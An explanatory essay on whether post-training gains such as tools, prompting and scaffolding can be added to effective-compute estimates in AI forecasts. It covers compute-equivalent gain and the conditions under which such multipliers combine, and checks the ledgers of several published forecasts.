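# Can post-training gains be added to effective compute?

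## Effective compute and compute-equivalent gain

Effective compute measures progress in artificial intelligence by treating better methods as extra computing power. Suppose a developer trains a model with a new technique, and older techniques would have needed ten times the computation to produce an equally good model. The developer's effective compute is then ten times its actual compute. Forecasters like the measure because it puts chip spending and research ideas on one scale, which they can project into the future. Some also include gains made after a model's main training run, such as those from teaching it to use a web browser or prompting it better.

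### Training compute and orders of magnitude

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that chips perform to train a model. The unit is the floating point operation (FLOP), roughly one addition or multiplication. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP by early 2026, and training compute for the most compute-intensive models had been growing about fivefold a year.

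Numbers that grow this fast are awkward to compare directly, so people count them in orders of magnitude (OOMs), that is, in factors of ten. The number of OOMs in a factor is its base-10 logarithm:

| Factor | 2x | 3x | 5x | 10x | 30x | 100x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOMs | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

Logarithms turn products into sums, so adding OOMs multiplies the factors they represent. For example, half an OOM (a factor of about 3) plus one OOM (a factor of 10) is 1.5 OOMs, or a factor of about 30. Adding 0.5 OOMs to a total of 5 or 6 roughly triples the underlying quantity, though a quick reader may mistake it for a small correction.

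### What developers do after pretraining

Developers first pretrain a model, teaching it to predict very large amounts of text and other data. This runs on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months and produces a base model. Developers then refine the base model in post-training. They may fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller and more specialised set of examples, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, and less from model size.

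Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, cast the net wider. Their term "post-training enhancement" covers any technique that improves a model's performance after its initial training. Earlier work on forecasting had concentrated on pretraining, and they wanted to know how much it was leaving out. They also had a policy reason. The fine-tuning that an enhancement needs typically costs less than 1% of the original training run, so many people who could never afford to train a leading model can afford to improve one. They sort the enhancements into five kinds:

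- Tools: a developer teaches the model to use outside software. Toolformer is a fairly small language model that its developers fine-tuned to call a calculator, a search engine, a calendar, a translation system and a question-answering system.
- Prompting: the user changes the text that goes into the model, for example by including a few solved problems or by asking it to reason step by step.
- Scaffolding: a program around the model structures its reasoning and passes information between copies of it. AutoGPT, an early example, has the model GPT-4 write a list of sub-tasks, rank them, store them in memory and work through them.
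- Solution choice: the model produces many candidate answers and some procedure picks one. In one case a second model, fine-tuned to judge solutions to mathematical word problems, rates 100 candidates and submits the best.
- Data: developers produce more or better material for fine-tuning. A model can write programming puzzles and attempt them, after which an ordinary code interpreter checks the attempts and the model trains on the correct ones.

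The kinds overlap, since a scaffold often generates several candidate answers too. The name is also a little misleading, because a better prompt involves no training. Bengio and colleagues treat scaffolding as part of "system integration", a separate stage after post-training. Sources may therefore differ on whether a figure for "post-training gains" includes prompts and scaffolds.

### Effective compute

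The idea of effective compute goes back to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), which measured progress in algorithms separately from growth in hardware. Hernandez and Brown counted how many operations later designs needed in training to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. By 2019, the most efficient design, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet.

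That 44 is the product of two reductions. EfficientNet-b0 needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images, and each pass took half as many operations. Multiplying 22 by 2 is valid here because total compute is the number of passes times the compute per pass.

Hernandez and Brown then multiplied the 300,000-fold growth in the compute of the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018 by their efficiency factor, which had reached 25 over the same period. They called the product, 7.5 million (in OOMs, 5.5 + 1.4 = 6.9), the growth in "effective compute". Effective compute is the compute it would take to match the systems of 2018 by scaling up the methods of 2012, with larger models, more data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that".

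They also called this part of their paper more speculative than the rest, with good reason. The 300,000 comes from the largest experiments of the period in any field, including systems that play Go, while the 25 comes from image classification at one fixed level of accuracy. They argued that 25 was more likely too low than too high, because machine translation had become about 60 times more efficient in three years and because their method does not count the advance that first makes a capability possible. They may well be right, but the product still depends on how far a number measured in one field applies to another.

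In general form, with C for training compute and k for the efficiency factor,

effective compute = k × C,

and so, in OOMs, log(effective compute) = log k + log C.

Suppose a family of models, all built by the same recipe, scores 40 on a test at 10^24 FLOP, 50 at 10^25 and 60 at 10^26. On a graph with compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis, these scores lie on a straight line that rises ten points per OOM. Now a researcher finds a better way to filter the training data, and a model trained with 10^24 FLOP scores 50 instead of 40. If the filter helps equally at every size, the whole line moves one OOM to the left. The old recipe would have needed 10^25 FLOP, ten times as much, to reach 50, so the new model's effective compute is 10^25 FLOP. A second improvement worth 3x would move the line about another half OOM, and the two shifts would add up to about 1.5 OOMs.

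The research organisation Epoch AI explains effective compute with a picture like this in its newsletter, but notes that it is oversimplified because it assumes the old and new lines are parallel. If they are not, k changes with the amount of compute. For this reason, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) express such gains as a function of compute instead of a single number in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

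Effective compute lets forecasters treat algorithmic progress and training compute as interchangeable. For example, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) multiplies training compute by an "algorithmic multiplier" and assumes that some function maps the product to a time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete at a given success rate. In such a forecast, doubling the multiplier has exactly the same effect on what AI can do as doubling the compute. The same holds for anything a forecaster enters as a multiplier, whether or not it is really interchangeable with compute.

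### Compute-equivalent gain

Studies of post-training enhancements usually report scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, rather than savings in compute. Points on different benchmarks are not worth the same. Davidson and colleagues ask how a gain of ten percentage points on MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems, compares with the same gain on a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and there is no obvious answer. Points also vary in value within a single test. Hernandez and Brown observe that going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is much more impressive than going from 89% to 94%. The first improvement removes nearly all of the remaining errors, while the second removes fewer than half.

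*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem mathematically. It treats a score as an S-shaped function of the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, multiplied by a steepness specific to the benchmark. The same capability gain can therefore raise scores by different amounts on different benchmarks. Suppose two benchmarks have a steepness of 4, and the first is exactly at a model's level while the second is one unit harder. If the model's capability rises by half a unit (slightly less than a year's progress at the frontier, by the paper's estimate), its score rises from 50% to 88% on the first benchmark and from 2% to 12% on the second.

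Ho and colleagues build their common scale from the scores alone, without using compute, so a common unit need not be compute. But there is a case for it. Research on scaling laws, the regular relationships between the size of a training run and the performance that results, has found training compute to be a good proxy for general capability. It is also the quantity that forecasters already extrapolate. Davidson and colleagues therefore translate each improvement into the extra training compute that would have bought it, and call the result the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). The procedure has four steps:

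1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model trained with the same compute C, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the training compute C′ at which a model without the enhancement would reach p*.
4. Divide. The CEG is C′/C.

In the invented family above, a model with 10^24 FLOP scores 40. Suppose a calculator raises its score to 47. Without the calculator, the family reaches 47 at about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, so the CEG is 5, or 0.7 OOMs. The CEG is meaningful only relative to this unenhanced family. The procedure also requires that developers train every model compute-optimally, so that no smaller budget would have achieved the same score. If training the large unenhanced models wasted some compute, C′ is too high and the CEG overstates the enhancement's benefit.

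Step 3 is the hard one because it concerns a model that perhaps nobody has trained. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments. They searched published papers for cases where a small enhanced model beat a larger plain one, and took the ratio of the two models' training compute as a lower bound on the CEG. For example, one version of AlphaCode, a system for solving programming problems, had 284 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and was trained on 354 billion tokens (fragments of text). Another had 1.1 billion parameters and was trained on 590 billion tokens. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the larger version used about six times as much. The small version solved 7.5% of the problems with six enhancements, while the large one solved 6.7% with none. A plain model would therefore need more than six times the small version's compute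 to match it, so the combined CEG of the six enhancements is above 6. When a paper reported results for plain models of three or more sizes, Davidson and colleagues could instead fit a curve and estimate C′ from it. They had little confidence in any single estimate but thought the estimates were informative as a group. Most of the enhancements had an estimated CEG above 5, and some were above 20.

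A CEG is closely related to Hernandez and Brown's efficiency factor. Hernandez and Brown measure how much compute the new method saves in reaching a fixed level of performance, whereas Davidson and colleagues fix the new method's compute and measure how much more the old method would need to match its performance. Davidson and colleagues note that the saving would be an equally valid definition of the gain, and that the two definitions agree if the gain is the same at every scale. On the graph with parallel lines, both are the horizontal distance between the lines.

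A CEG is a multiple of training compute, so it has the right form to enter in the formula for effective compute. But Davidson and colleagues warn that a CEG of 5 on a particular benchmark "doesn't necessarily imply" that the enhancement is as useful overall as five times the training compute. More training compute tends to improve a model at nearly everything, while many enhancements are narrow and can help a great deal on one test and not at all on another. The calculator in the example matches a fivefold increase in compute on a test with plenty of arithmetic, but the fivefold increase would probably have improved the model's translation and programming as well. Davidson and colleagues offer the CEG to give a rough sense of an enhancement's significance, and for that purpose it does not matter much that the 5 was measured on one test.

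*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay on how fast AI might transform the world, estimates that effective compute from pretraining is growing more than tenfold a year, counting both larger training runs and better algorithms. It then adds a further threefold a year for post-training enhancements, a figure from an informal estimate by the AI developer Anthropic. Multiplying ten by three gives thirtyfold growth a year, or 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs). But the ten measures compute that developers have spent or saved in pretraining, while the three measures the benefits of tools, prompts, scaffolds and other enhancements after converting them into compute. Thirtyfold is a rate of growth in effective compute only under conditions where both numbers multiply the same quantity.

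## Finding what a forecast has added

Three estimates of AI progress come to about tenfold a year, but each measures something different. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report on how AI might move beyond human level, multiplies the gains from better hardware, larger investment in hardware and more efficient algorithms. The "over 10x" in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, covers raw compute and pretraining efficiency but not post-training. A newsletter from Epoch AI gives a best guess of tenfold for software alone, including both pretraining and post-training. If raw compute also grows 4.5x a year, as MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate, the newsletter's guess implies that effective compute grows 45x a year.

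To compare such figures, a reader has to reconstruct each forecast's list of multipliers and their combined total, parts of which may be in captions and footnotes. The forecasts below differ mainly in their treatment of post-training. Some forecasters describe its gains but leave them out of the total, some include them as a separate multiplier, and some combine them with all other software improvements in a single term.

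### Post-training kept out of the total

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out his method of "counting the OOMs" in *Situational Awareness*' first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024). He argues that by 2027 AI models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He looks at the four years before GPT-4 and the four years after it, and counts three drivers of progress: training compute, algorithmic efficiency and "unhobbling", his word for gains that unlock abilities a base model already has but cannot use. His estimates give this ledger:

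| Driver | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5–4 OOMs | 2–3 OOMs |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1–2 OOMs | 1–3 OOMs |
| Total "base" effective compute | 4.5–6 OOMs | 3–6 OOMs, best guess about 5 |
| Unhobbling | from base model to chatbot | from chatbot to agent |

The bottom row has no numbers, and the total leaves it out. Aschenbrenner's main graph leaves it out too, as he notes in the caption.

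His best guess of 5 OOMs, or 100,000x, is higher than his trends suggest. He puts compute and algorithms at about 0.5 OOMs a year each, which adds up to 4 OOMs in four years. His best guess for algorithms is 2 OOMs, so about 3 must come from compute. That is the top of his range for compute and would take a cluster costing $100 billion or more. He calls 2 OOMs of compute very likely and 3 only plausible.

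Aschenbrenner is less consistent about unhobbling. Early in the chapter he promises to trace all three drivers in units of effective compute. Later he says of the gains from unhobbling that it is "hard to put these on a unified effective compute scale" with the other two, but in the same sentence he calls them huge and at least roughly similar in magnitude to the gains from either of the others.

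Aschenbrenner's evidence supports "huge" better than it supports any particular number, because it comes in several units. Two of his figures are in compute. He credits chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step, with the equivalent of more than 10x effective compute on mathematics and reasoning problems, and he cites a survey range of 5–30x on many benchmarks for a group of techniques including tools and scaffolding. He also cites a finding about reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Human raters liked a small model with this training as much as a model over 100 times larger without it, but a hundredfold difference in size is a hundredfold difference in training compute only if both models train on the same amount of text. A later update to GPT-4 gained nearly 100 points on a chatbot leaderboard,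 which he compares with the gap between two models whose prices differ about fiftyfold. His last example is a set of success rates, which he does not convert into compute. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-4 on tasks that require it to act as an agent. The base model succeeded on 5% of them, the version OpenAI first released on 20%, and a version with better post-training, tools and scaffolding on nearly 40%.

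Aschenbrenner does not add a number for unhobbling to his projection of 5 OOMs, although he does convert single techniques and, conditionally, longer thinking time into effective compute. A reader who took "roughly similar magnitude" to mean, say, 2 more OOMs would raise the projection to 7, or from 100,000x to 10,000,000x.

He keeps unhobbling separate because it extends what people can use the model for. Algorithmic efficiencies, as he defines them, produce a better base model for the same compute, so they "straightforwardly" act as multipliers. He argues that more base compute makes the chatbot smarter, while unhobbling turns it into something like a remote colleague who can work on a project for weeks. He accepts that unhobbling might disappoint and leave us with expert chatbots instead of expert coworkers. In a single total, this failure would look the same as a smaller cluster, because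 both would lower the total by some orders of magnitude.

Keeping the term separate therefore preserves a real distinction, but it also makes the forecast harder to check. An AI that does a researcher's job must work independently for long periods, and Aschenbrenner expects that ability to come largely from unhobbling. So his 5 OOMs alone are not enough to support the 2027 claim, much of which depends on unhobbling, the row without numbers.

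The row for unhobbling can easily disappear when others use Aschenbrenner's work. *From AGI to ASI* cites him for combining hardware, investment and algorithms into "a single growth rate of effective compute", which it conservatively puts at one OOM a year. This matches his two base trends (0.5 + 0.5), so it is a fair use of his method. But there is no separate term for unhobbling, and a reader who sees only the rate would not know that Aschenbrenner had a third driver, which he thought about as important as the other two. The definition of algorithmic efficiency doesn't settle where post-training belongs either, because that depends on whether one measures the performance of the base model or of the finished product.

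### Post-training as an extra multiplier

MacAskill and Moorhouse put the gain from post-training at 3x a year, a figure they take from Anthropic. Their "over 10x" for pretraining is the product of 4.5x for training compute and 3x for better algorithms. Multiplying all three factors gives 40.5x, but they write "more than 30x" because they round the pretraining figure down to 10x. They include post-training because they want to describe the capabilities of the best models, and a total without it would be too low for that.

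They also acknowledge that little evidence supports the 3x for post-training, which they later call "purported". They take the figure from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its models. They note that the historical record is short, since nearly all the enhancements in the survey by Davidson and colleagues date from 2022 and 2023. In another footnote, they qualify the thirtyfold rate. Compute and algorithms are complements, so each is worth more when the other grows too, and one cannot infer performance from a gain of many orders of magnitude in just one of them.

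MacAskill and Moorhouse then apply their factors to the period from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and conclude that effective compute probably grew by "closer to ten million-fold". Their footnotes show what went into this:

| Factor | Size | Period | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | about 10,000x | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | Epoch AI's estimates for the two models |
| Pretraining efficiency | 5–50x | GPT-2 to GPT-4, with deductions | trend of 3x a year |
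| Post-training | about 20x | GPT-3 to GPT-4 (2.75 years) | Anthropic's 3x a year |

The two factors cover different periods. Four years of pretraining progress at 3x a year would be 81x, but MacAskill and Moorhouse reduce this to 5–50x because GPT-3 apparently brought no major algorithmic innovations and GPT-4 had reportedly finished training by August 2022, months before its release. They count post-training gains from GPT-3 onward, since most of the enhancements came later, and 2.75 years at 3x a year gives about 20x. Using different periods is sensible, because a factor should cover the period in which it operated and developers can go on improving a model after pretraining ends. The post-training rate is the weak point, because they introduce 3x as what post-training "currently" provides but apply it here to 2020–2023.

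The total also depends on rounding. Multiplying 10,000 by 5–50 gives 50,000 to 500,000, which the forecast reports as 100,000 to one million. Multiplying the unrounded range by another 20 for post-training gives one to ten million. Ten million is the top of the range these factors imply, before allowing for uncertainty in GPT-4's training compute or in the 3x.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a second "ten million-fold" figure a few pages later, this time as a forecast for the coming decade. It is the product of 10,000x more training compute and 1,000x better algorithms, and includes nothing for post-training. The earlier figure, for the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4, does include post-training, so the matching totals don't imply that the next decade would repeat that step.

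MacAskill and Moorhouse make this kind of mistake in a footnote that calculates how long another leap like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 would take. They use one million for the size of the leap, which excludes post-training, and 30x a year for the speed, which includes it, and get just over four years. If both numbers exclude post-training, a millionfold increase takes six years at 10x a year, or a little over five at the 13.5x that their two rates imply. If both include it, a ten-millionfold increase at 30x a year takes about 4.7 years. The error is not enormous, but it makes progress look faster, and nobody could find it from the headline figures.

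Their table of projections for the decade has rows for training compute, algorithmic efficiency and inference compute, but again none for post-training. They present the omission as cautious, since including the 3x would only raise the growth rate. In their rapid scenario, however, AI systems speed up research on algorithms, data and post-training, and only the algorithmic efficiency row could include the resulting gains. A forecaster can therefore leave out post-training gains in one part of a paper and count them as algorithmic efficiency in another.

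### Everything in one software term

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses a single quantity, effective compute, throughout its forecasting model. In the December 2025 version, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), effective compute is training compute multiplied only by software efficiency, and a milestone arrives when effective compute reaches the required level. The first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace the entire coding staff of a company developing advanced AI.

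Earlier forecasting models estimated the required level by comparing AI training with the computation in a human brain. The AI Futures Project thinks that performance on benchmarks is now better evidence. It extrapolates METR's measurements of time horizon and guesses which horizon an Automated Coder would need. METR measures AI models as people use them, after post-training and with scaffolding. The forecasting model attributes their progress only to training compute and software efficiency, so software efficiency has to include any contribution from post-training. It also has to include improvements in data, which the group assumes are proportional to progress in algorithms.

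This avoids the problem Aschenbrenner could not solve, of working out what a scaffold is worth in compute, because the benchmark trend already reflects it. But the forecast depends heavily on how fast the one software term grows. Eli Lifland, who worked on both models, explains in episode *50* (2026) of AXRP, a podcast on AI risk, how the older *AI 2027* model got this wrong. It assumed that if AI assistance doubled the speed of software research, software efficiency would also improve twice as fast, which ignored diminishing returns, since the easiest improvements come first. Near the limits of what algorithms can achieve, Lifland says, even an AI that speeds up research a millionfold would make very little progress. In the newer model, each additional unit of research effort multiplies software efficiency by less than the one before. The update moved the group's median date for full automation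 of coding about three to five years later, mainly because of better modelling of how AI speeds up research.

In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project stopped showing effective compute by default. It now shows the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. One reason is that effective compute already requires a measure of capability, because calculating it means finding the training compute that would give "equal capability". The group also finds the idea that training compute is a single number determining capability "increasingly fraught".

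The underlying quantity is still there, however. The model treats the ECI as a straight-line function of the logarithm of effective compute, fixed so that today's value is 161 and the current growth is 15 points a year. If E is effective compute, E₀ is its present value and g is its present growth in OOMs a year, then

ECI = 161 + 15 × (log E − log E₀) / g.

As long as effective compute keeps growing at the rate g, the index rises 15 points a year whatever g is. Forecasters who assume growth of 1 OOM a year and 1.5 OOMs a year will therefore make the same forecast. Their forecasts differ when one of the inputs slows down. Suppose raw compute contributes 0.5 OOMs a year and then stops growing, while software continues at its old pace. The index slows to 7.5 points a year if g = 1, but only to 10 if g = 1.5, because software then accounted for a larger share of the progress. So a ledger with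 one software term doesn't need a separate figure for post-training while all the trends hold, but the split between compute and software has to be right if they don't.

A single term also hides differences in how improvements reach users. The 2026 version simulates the leading developer's training run because it assumes that software improvements take effect only once the developer has trained a model with them. That is true of a better architecture, but a better prompt or scaffold can work immediately on an existing model.

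Epoch AI made a similar choice in *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation might affect the economy. In the model, spending on chips and research increases the supply of effective compute, and effective compute determines which tasks AI can perform. Software efficiency, measured in "effective FLOP per FLOP", multiplies both training and inference compute. Epoch AI uses one measure mainly because it is simple enough to put into an economic model and because research on scaling laws suggests that few other factors predict AI progress as well as compute adjusted for better software.

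GATE does list one gain separately. Running a model for longer, or letting it try many answers, can extend what it can do, so GATE multiplies training compute by an extra factor for inference. In its example, giving a model trained with 10^30 effective FLOP 100 times as much compute at the time of use is equivalent to training with 10^31, so the factor is only 10. Some of what Davidson and colleagues call post-training enhancements, such as choosing the best of many answers, would count in GATE as inference gains rather than software gains.

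*GATE* acknowledges that its single measure puts improvements that make existing abilities cheaper on the same scale as breakthroughs that create new ones. A technique that halves the cost of running a model may not enable any new tasks, while a new architecture may enable new tasks but save little on existing ones. The measure also omits the supply and quality of data, and how the value of an improvement can vary with the scale of training. It treats all compute as alike, although some training steps must happen in sequence, and beyond roughly 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP, delays in moving data could severely limit a training run however many chips the developer has. As a result, AI might automate important tasks earlier or later than *GATE* predicts.

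The difference between achieving existing abilities with less compute and gaining new ones is close to Aschenbrenner's distinction between algorithmic efficiency and unhobbling. He leaves new abilities out of his sum. GATE includes both, because its designers think researchers understand the relationship between the two kinds of progress too poorly to model them separately. Aschenbrenner can describe part of his argument in words because he is writing an essay, but GATE's equations need a number for software.

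A forecast may define a term to include post-training but give it a value that leaves post-training out. GATE supports its measure with studies in which the compute needed for a given accuracy halves every 9 to 16 months, an improvement of 1.7x to 2.5x a year. One of these studies, Hernandez and Brown's work on image classifiers, involved no tools or prompts. Epoch AI's newsletter warns that existing estimates of software progress do not fully capture post-training, partly because developers publish too little about the compute they use for it. Its own best guess, which counts that compute, is 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. MacAskill and Moorhouse's two software factors multiply to 9x, but this is weak confirmation because the interval would also have included 3x.

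### What to write down

Anyone who wants to check a forecast's total can write each factor on its own line and record five things about it.

- Terms: list every driver the forecaster relies on, including those without a number. If post-training is missing, look at how the forecaster defines software progress and whether the data come from base models or finished ones.
- Units: note what the factor multiplies. It may be training compute, inference compute, model size or price. Note also whether it is a yearly rate or a total, since 3x a year becomes 81x after four years.
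- Baseline: find the model that counts as 1. On METR's tasks, GPT-4's success rate rose eightfold from the base model but only twofold from the version OpenAI first released. A projection that starts from the released version can use only the twofold rise.
- Dates: write down when each factor starts and stops, and the years from which its rate comes.
- Source: trace each number to a measurement, a survey or somebody's guess. Two forecasts that both take 3x from Anthropic provide one piece of evidence between them.

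The reader can then multiply the lines and compare the product with the published total. A small discrepancy is usually due to rounding, like the difference between 40.5x and "more than 30x". A discrepancy of about an order of magnitude may mean that the forecaster has included post-training in one place and left it out in another.

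## Testing whether two multipliers can be combined

Suppose a forecaster multiplies a model's training compute by 5 to account for a post-training enhancement. The result is right if the enhanced model performs like one trained with five times the compute but without the enhancement. This is true by definition on the test where researchers measured the 5x. Researchers have to check whether it is also true on other tests, at other model sizes and alongside other improvements, and most forecasts depend on the answer.

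### The conditions for a general multiplier

Let fᵢ(C) be the score on task i of a plain model trained with compute C, and let gᵢ(C) be the score of the same model with the enhancement. To match gᵢ(C), a plain model needs compute fᵢ⁻¹(gᵢ(C)), where fᵢ⁻¹ turns a score back into the training compute that yields it. The multiplier is the ratio of that compute to C:

mᵢ(C) = fᵢ⁻¹(gᵢ(C)) / C.

This is the CEG of Davidson and colleagues with the task and the training compute made explicit. In logarithms,

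log fᵢ⁻¹(gᵢ(C)) = log C + log mᵢ(C).

The second equation only rearranges the first, so the sum is valid for one task at one amount of compute whenever the multiplier mᵢ(C) exists. The multiplier does not exist if no plain model, however large, could reach the enhanced score. Davidson and colleagues therefore give no CEG for many agent scaffolds. A plain language model cannot run code or browse the web, so no amount of extra training compute would let it match a model whose scaffold allows this.

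A ledger needs more than this, because its total is supposed to describe capability in general. There has to be a single number m such that

gᵢ(C) = fᵢ(m × C)

for every task and every amount of compute that the forecast covers. Applying fᵢ⁻¹ to both sides and dividing by C gives mᵢ(C) = m. The left side could vary with the task and with compute, but the right side cannot. If the ledger also contains other improvements, m has to stay the same when developers adopt those too. So log m can go into the sum as one general term only under these conditions:

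- Same across tasks: the enhancement is worth as much compute on one task as on another. Otherwise the total is right for some tasks and wrong for the rest.
- Constant in compute: the enhancement is worth the same factor to a small model as to a large one. Otherwise a number measured on today's models is wrong for the larger models in the forecast.
- Unchanged by other improvements: the enhancement is worth the same factor with or without them. Otherwise the total is too high where the improvements do the same job, and too low where one makes the other more useful.

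The first two conditions mean that, on a graph of score against the logarithm of compute, the enhancement shifts every task's curve left by the same distance without changing its shape. The curves don't have to be straight.

Suppose a new pretraining recipe multiplies effective compute by k, so that a plain model trained with it scores fᵢ(kC), and let hᵢ(C) be the score with both the recipe and the enhancement. The condition about other improvements is that hᵢ(C) = fᵢ(kmC), and the total log C + log k + log m is right only if this holds. It follows from the other two conditions if the recipe really is equivalent to more compute, because the enhancement then has the same effect on the new model as on an old model trained with kC, so hᵢ(C) = gᵢ(kC) = fᵢ(mkC).

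Two models that score the same without an enhancement may respond differently to it. Suppose a better selection of training text is worth 10x and a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning is worth 5x, each measured alone. If the new text is full of worked solutions, the model may reason step by step without the prompt, and the prompt might then be worth only 2x. The combined gain would be 20x (1.3 OOMs), while multiplying the separate gains gives 50x (1.7 OOMs). Davidson and colleagues suspect that, for reasons like this, combined gains are usually well below the product, but they had too little data to test it.

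### One task or capability in general

A claim about one task does not necessarily hold for the model as a whole. If the calculator's multiplier is 5x on an arithmetic test and 1x (no gain) on a translation test, the sum is valid for each test separately, but no single multiplier fits both. Averaging the two logarithms gives 2.2x, which is too low for arithmetic and too high for translation.

Someone forecasting the speed of AI research may need only a multiplier that is the same across the tasks of that research, even if it differs elsewhere. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve AI algorithms, from "broad" ones, which affect economic output. In its model, narrow capabilities can help accelerate algorithmic progress while broad ones lag behind. A forecast that uses such a multiplier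 applies only to the tasks it covers. For example, an effective-compute estimate based on coding gains can support a date for automated coding, but not for automated law or medicine.

### How the slope sets the multiplier

Even on one task, calculating a multiplier requires measuring both how much the enhancement helps and how much extra compute helps. Errors in the second measurement are easy to overlook.

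One of Davidson and colleagues' estimates shows the calculation clearly. It concerns a verifier, a model that rates candidate solutions to mathematical problems. The usual way to train one is to check only whether each solution's final answer is right. With process supervision, people check every step of the reasoning, and the verifier learns from their judgements. This raised the score by about 8 percentage points. For comparison, a model pretrained with roughly 200 times as much compute, but without process supervision, scored 72% instead of 52%. If scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, 8 points are worth 8/20 of the logarithm of 200, and

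m = 200^(8/20) ≈ 8.

Now suppose that 200 times the compute had bought only 10 points instead of 20. The same 8-point gain would be worth 200^(8/10), or about 69x. Process supervision would be no better than before, and only the alternative would be worse. In general, if the score rises b points per OOM of compute and the enhancement adds Δ points, then

log m = Δ / b.

Halving the slope b doubles log m, which squares the multiplier, raising it from 8.3 to about 69. Its entry in the ledger grows from 0.9 to 1.8 OOMs. Smaller errors also change the multiplier, which would be about 6 if the true difference between the two models were 24 points and about 14 if it were 16 points.

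As the slope approaches zero, the multiplier grows without limit. Davidson and colleagues therefore warn that a very large CEG may mean that compute does little for that test, rather than that the enhancement does a lot. If the slope is negative, the result is meaningless. On Aqua, a set of algebra problems, a model with 175 billion parameters did worse than one with 52 billion, and the formula gave chain-of-thought prompting a CEG of 0.05. A forecaster who used that figure would subtract 1.3 OOMs for the prompt, even though it raised the larger model's score by more than 10 points.

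The slope can also change along a single curve, so a constant gain in points is not a constant multiplier. Epoch AI's newsletter notes that a straight line makes little sense for benchmark scores, which cannot go above 100%. If plain models gain 20 points per OOM in the middle of a test's range and 5 points per OOM near the top, an enhancement that always adds 5 points is worth 1.8x in the middle and 10x near the top.

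Estimates of pretraining efficiency have the same weakness. Ho and colleagues estimated how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. To do this, they needed the slope of capability against log compute, which they took from three generations of LLaMA, Meta's family of openly released models. Slopes of 0.20, 0.18 and 0.12 capability units per factor of e in compute gave efficiency gains of 4x, 5x and 20x a year, respectively. A flatter slope raises the estimate in two ways. Growth in compute explains less of the observed progress, so more is attributed to efficiency, and each unit attributed to efficiency converts into more compute. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the flattest slope, which came from LLaMA 3.1, but had no strong reason to exclude it.

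Two multipliers can both be expressed as multiples of training compute without sharing a unit. If a forecaster takes the efficiency factor from a model family whose capability rises slowly with compute, and the post-training factor from one whose capability rises quickly, an order of magnitude in the first factor represents a smaller capability gain than one in the second. The safest remedy is to convert both gains using the same family of plain models and the same tests.

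### When the multiplier grows with compute

In the invented family of models used earlier, plain models gain ten points per OOM. Now add an enhancement that helps larger models more, so that enhanced models gain twelve:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Plain score | Enhanced score | Plain compute needed to match (FLOP) | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 40 | 45 | 10^24.5 | 3.2x |
| 10^25 | 50 | 57 | 10^25.7 | 5x |
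| 10^26 | 60 | 69 | 10^26.9 | 8x |

If b is the slope for plain models, b′ the slope for enhanced ones and C₀ any starting point, the multiplier follows

log m(C) = log m(C₀) + (b′/b − 1) × log(C/C₀).

Here b′/b is 1.2, so every OOM of compute adds 0.2 OOMs to the multiplier. A forecaster who measures a multiplier of 3.2x at 10^24 FLOP and expects compute to grow a hundredfold would add 0.5 OOMs for the enhancement to 2 for compute and get 2.5. But the enhanced model at 10^26 FLOP matches a plain model at 10^26.9, which is 2.9 OOMs above 10^24. Whether the missing 0.4 is attributed to compute or to the enhancement depends on which comes first. If developers apply the enhancement before scaling up, it appears to contribute 0.5 OOMs and compute 2.4, but if they scale up first, compute appears to contribute 2 and the enhancement 0.9.

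In the same example, two definitions that agree when the curves are parallel give different values. At 10^25 FLOP, the enhanced model does as well as a plain model with 5 times the compute. But to match the plain model's score of 50, an enhanced model needs 10^24.4 FLOP, a reduction of only 3.8x. Davidson and colleagues use the first definition, while Gundlach and colleagues use the second. Gundlach and colleagues also distinguish a CEG function, which covers a range of compute, from a CEG multiplier, which is the function's value at one point. Each figure in the table's last column is a multiplier, but forecasting beyond the point of measurement requires the function.

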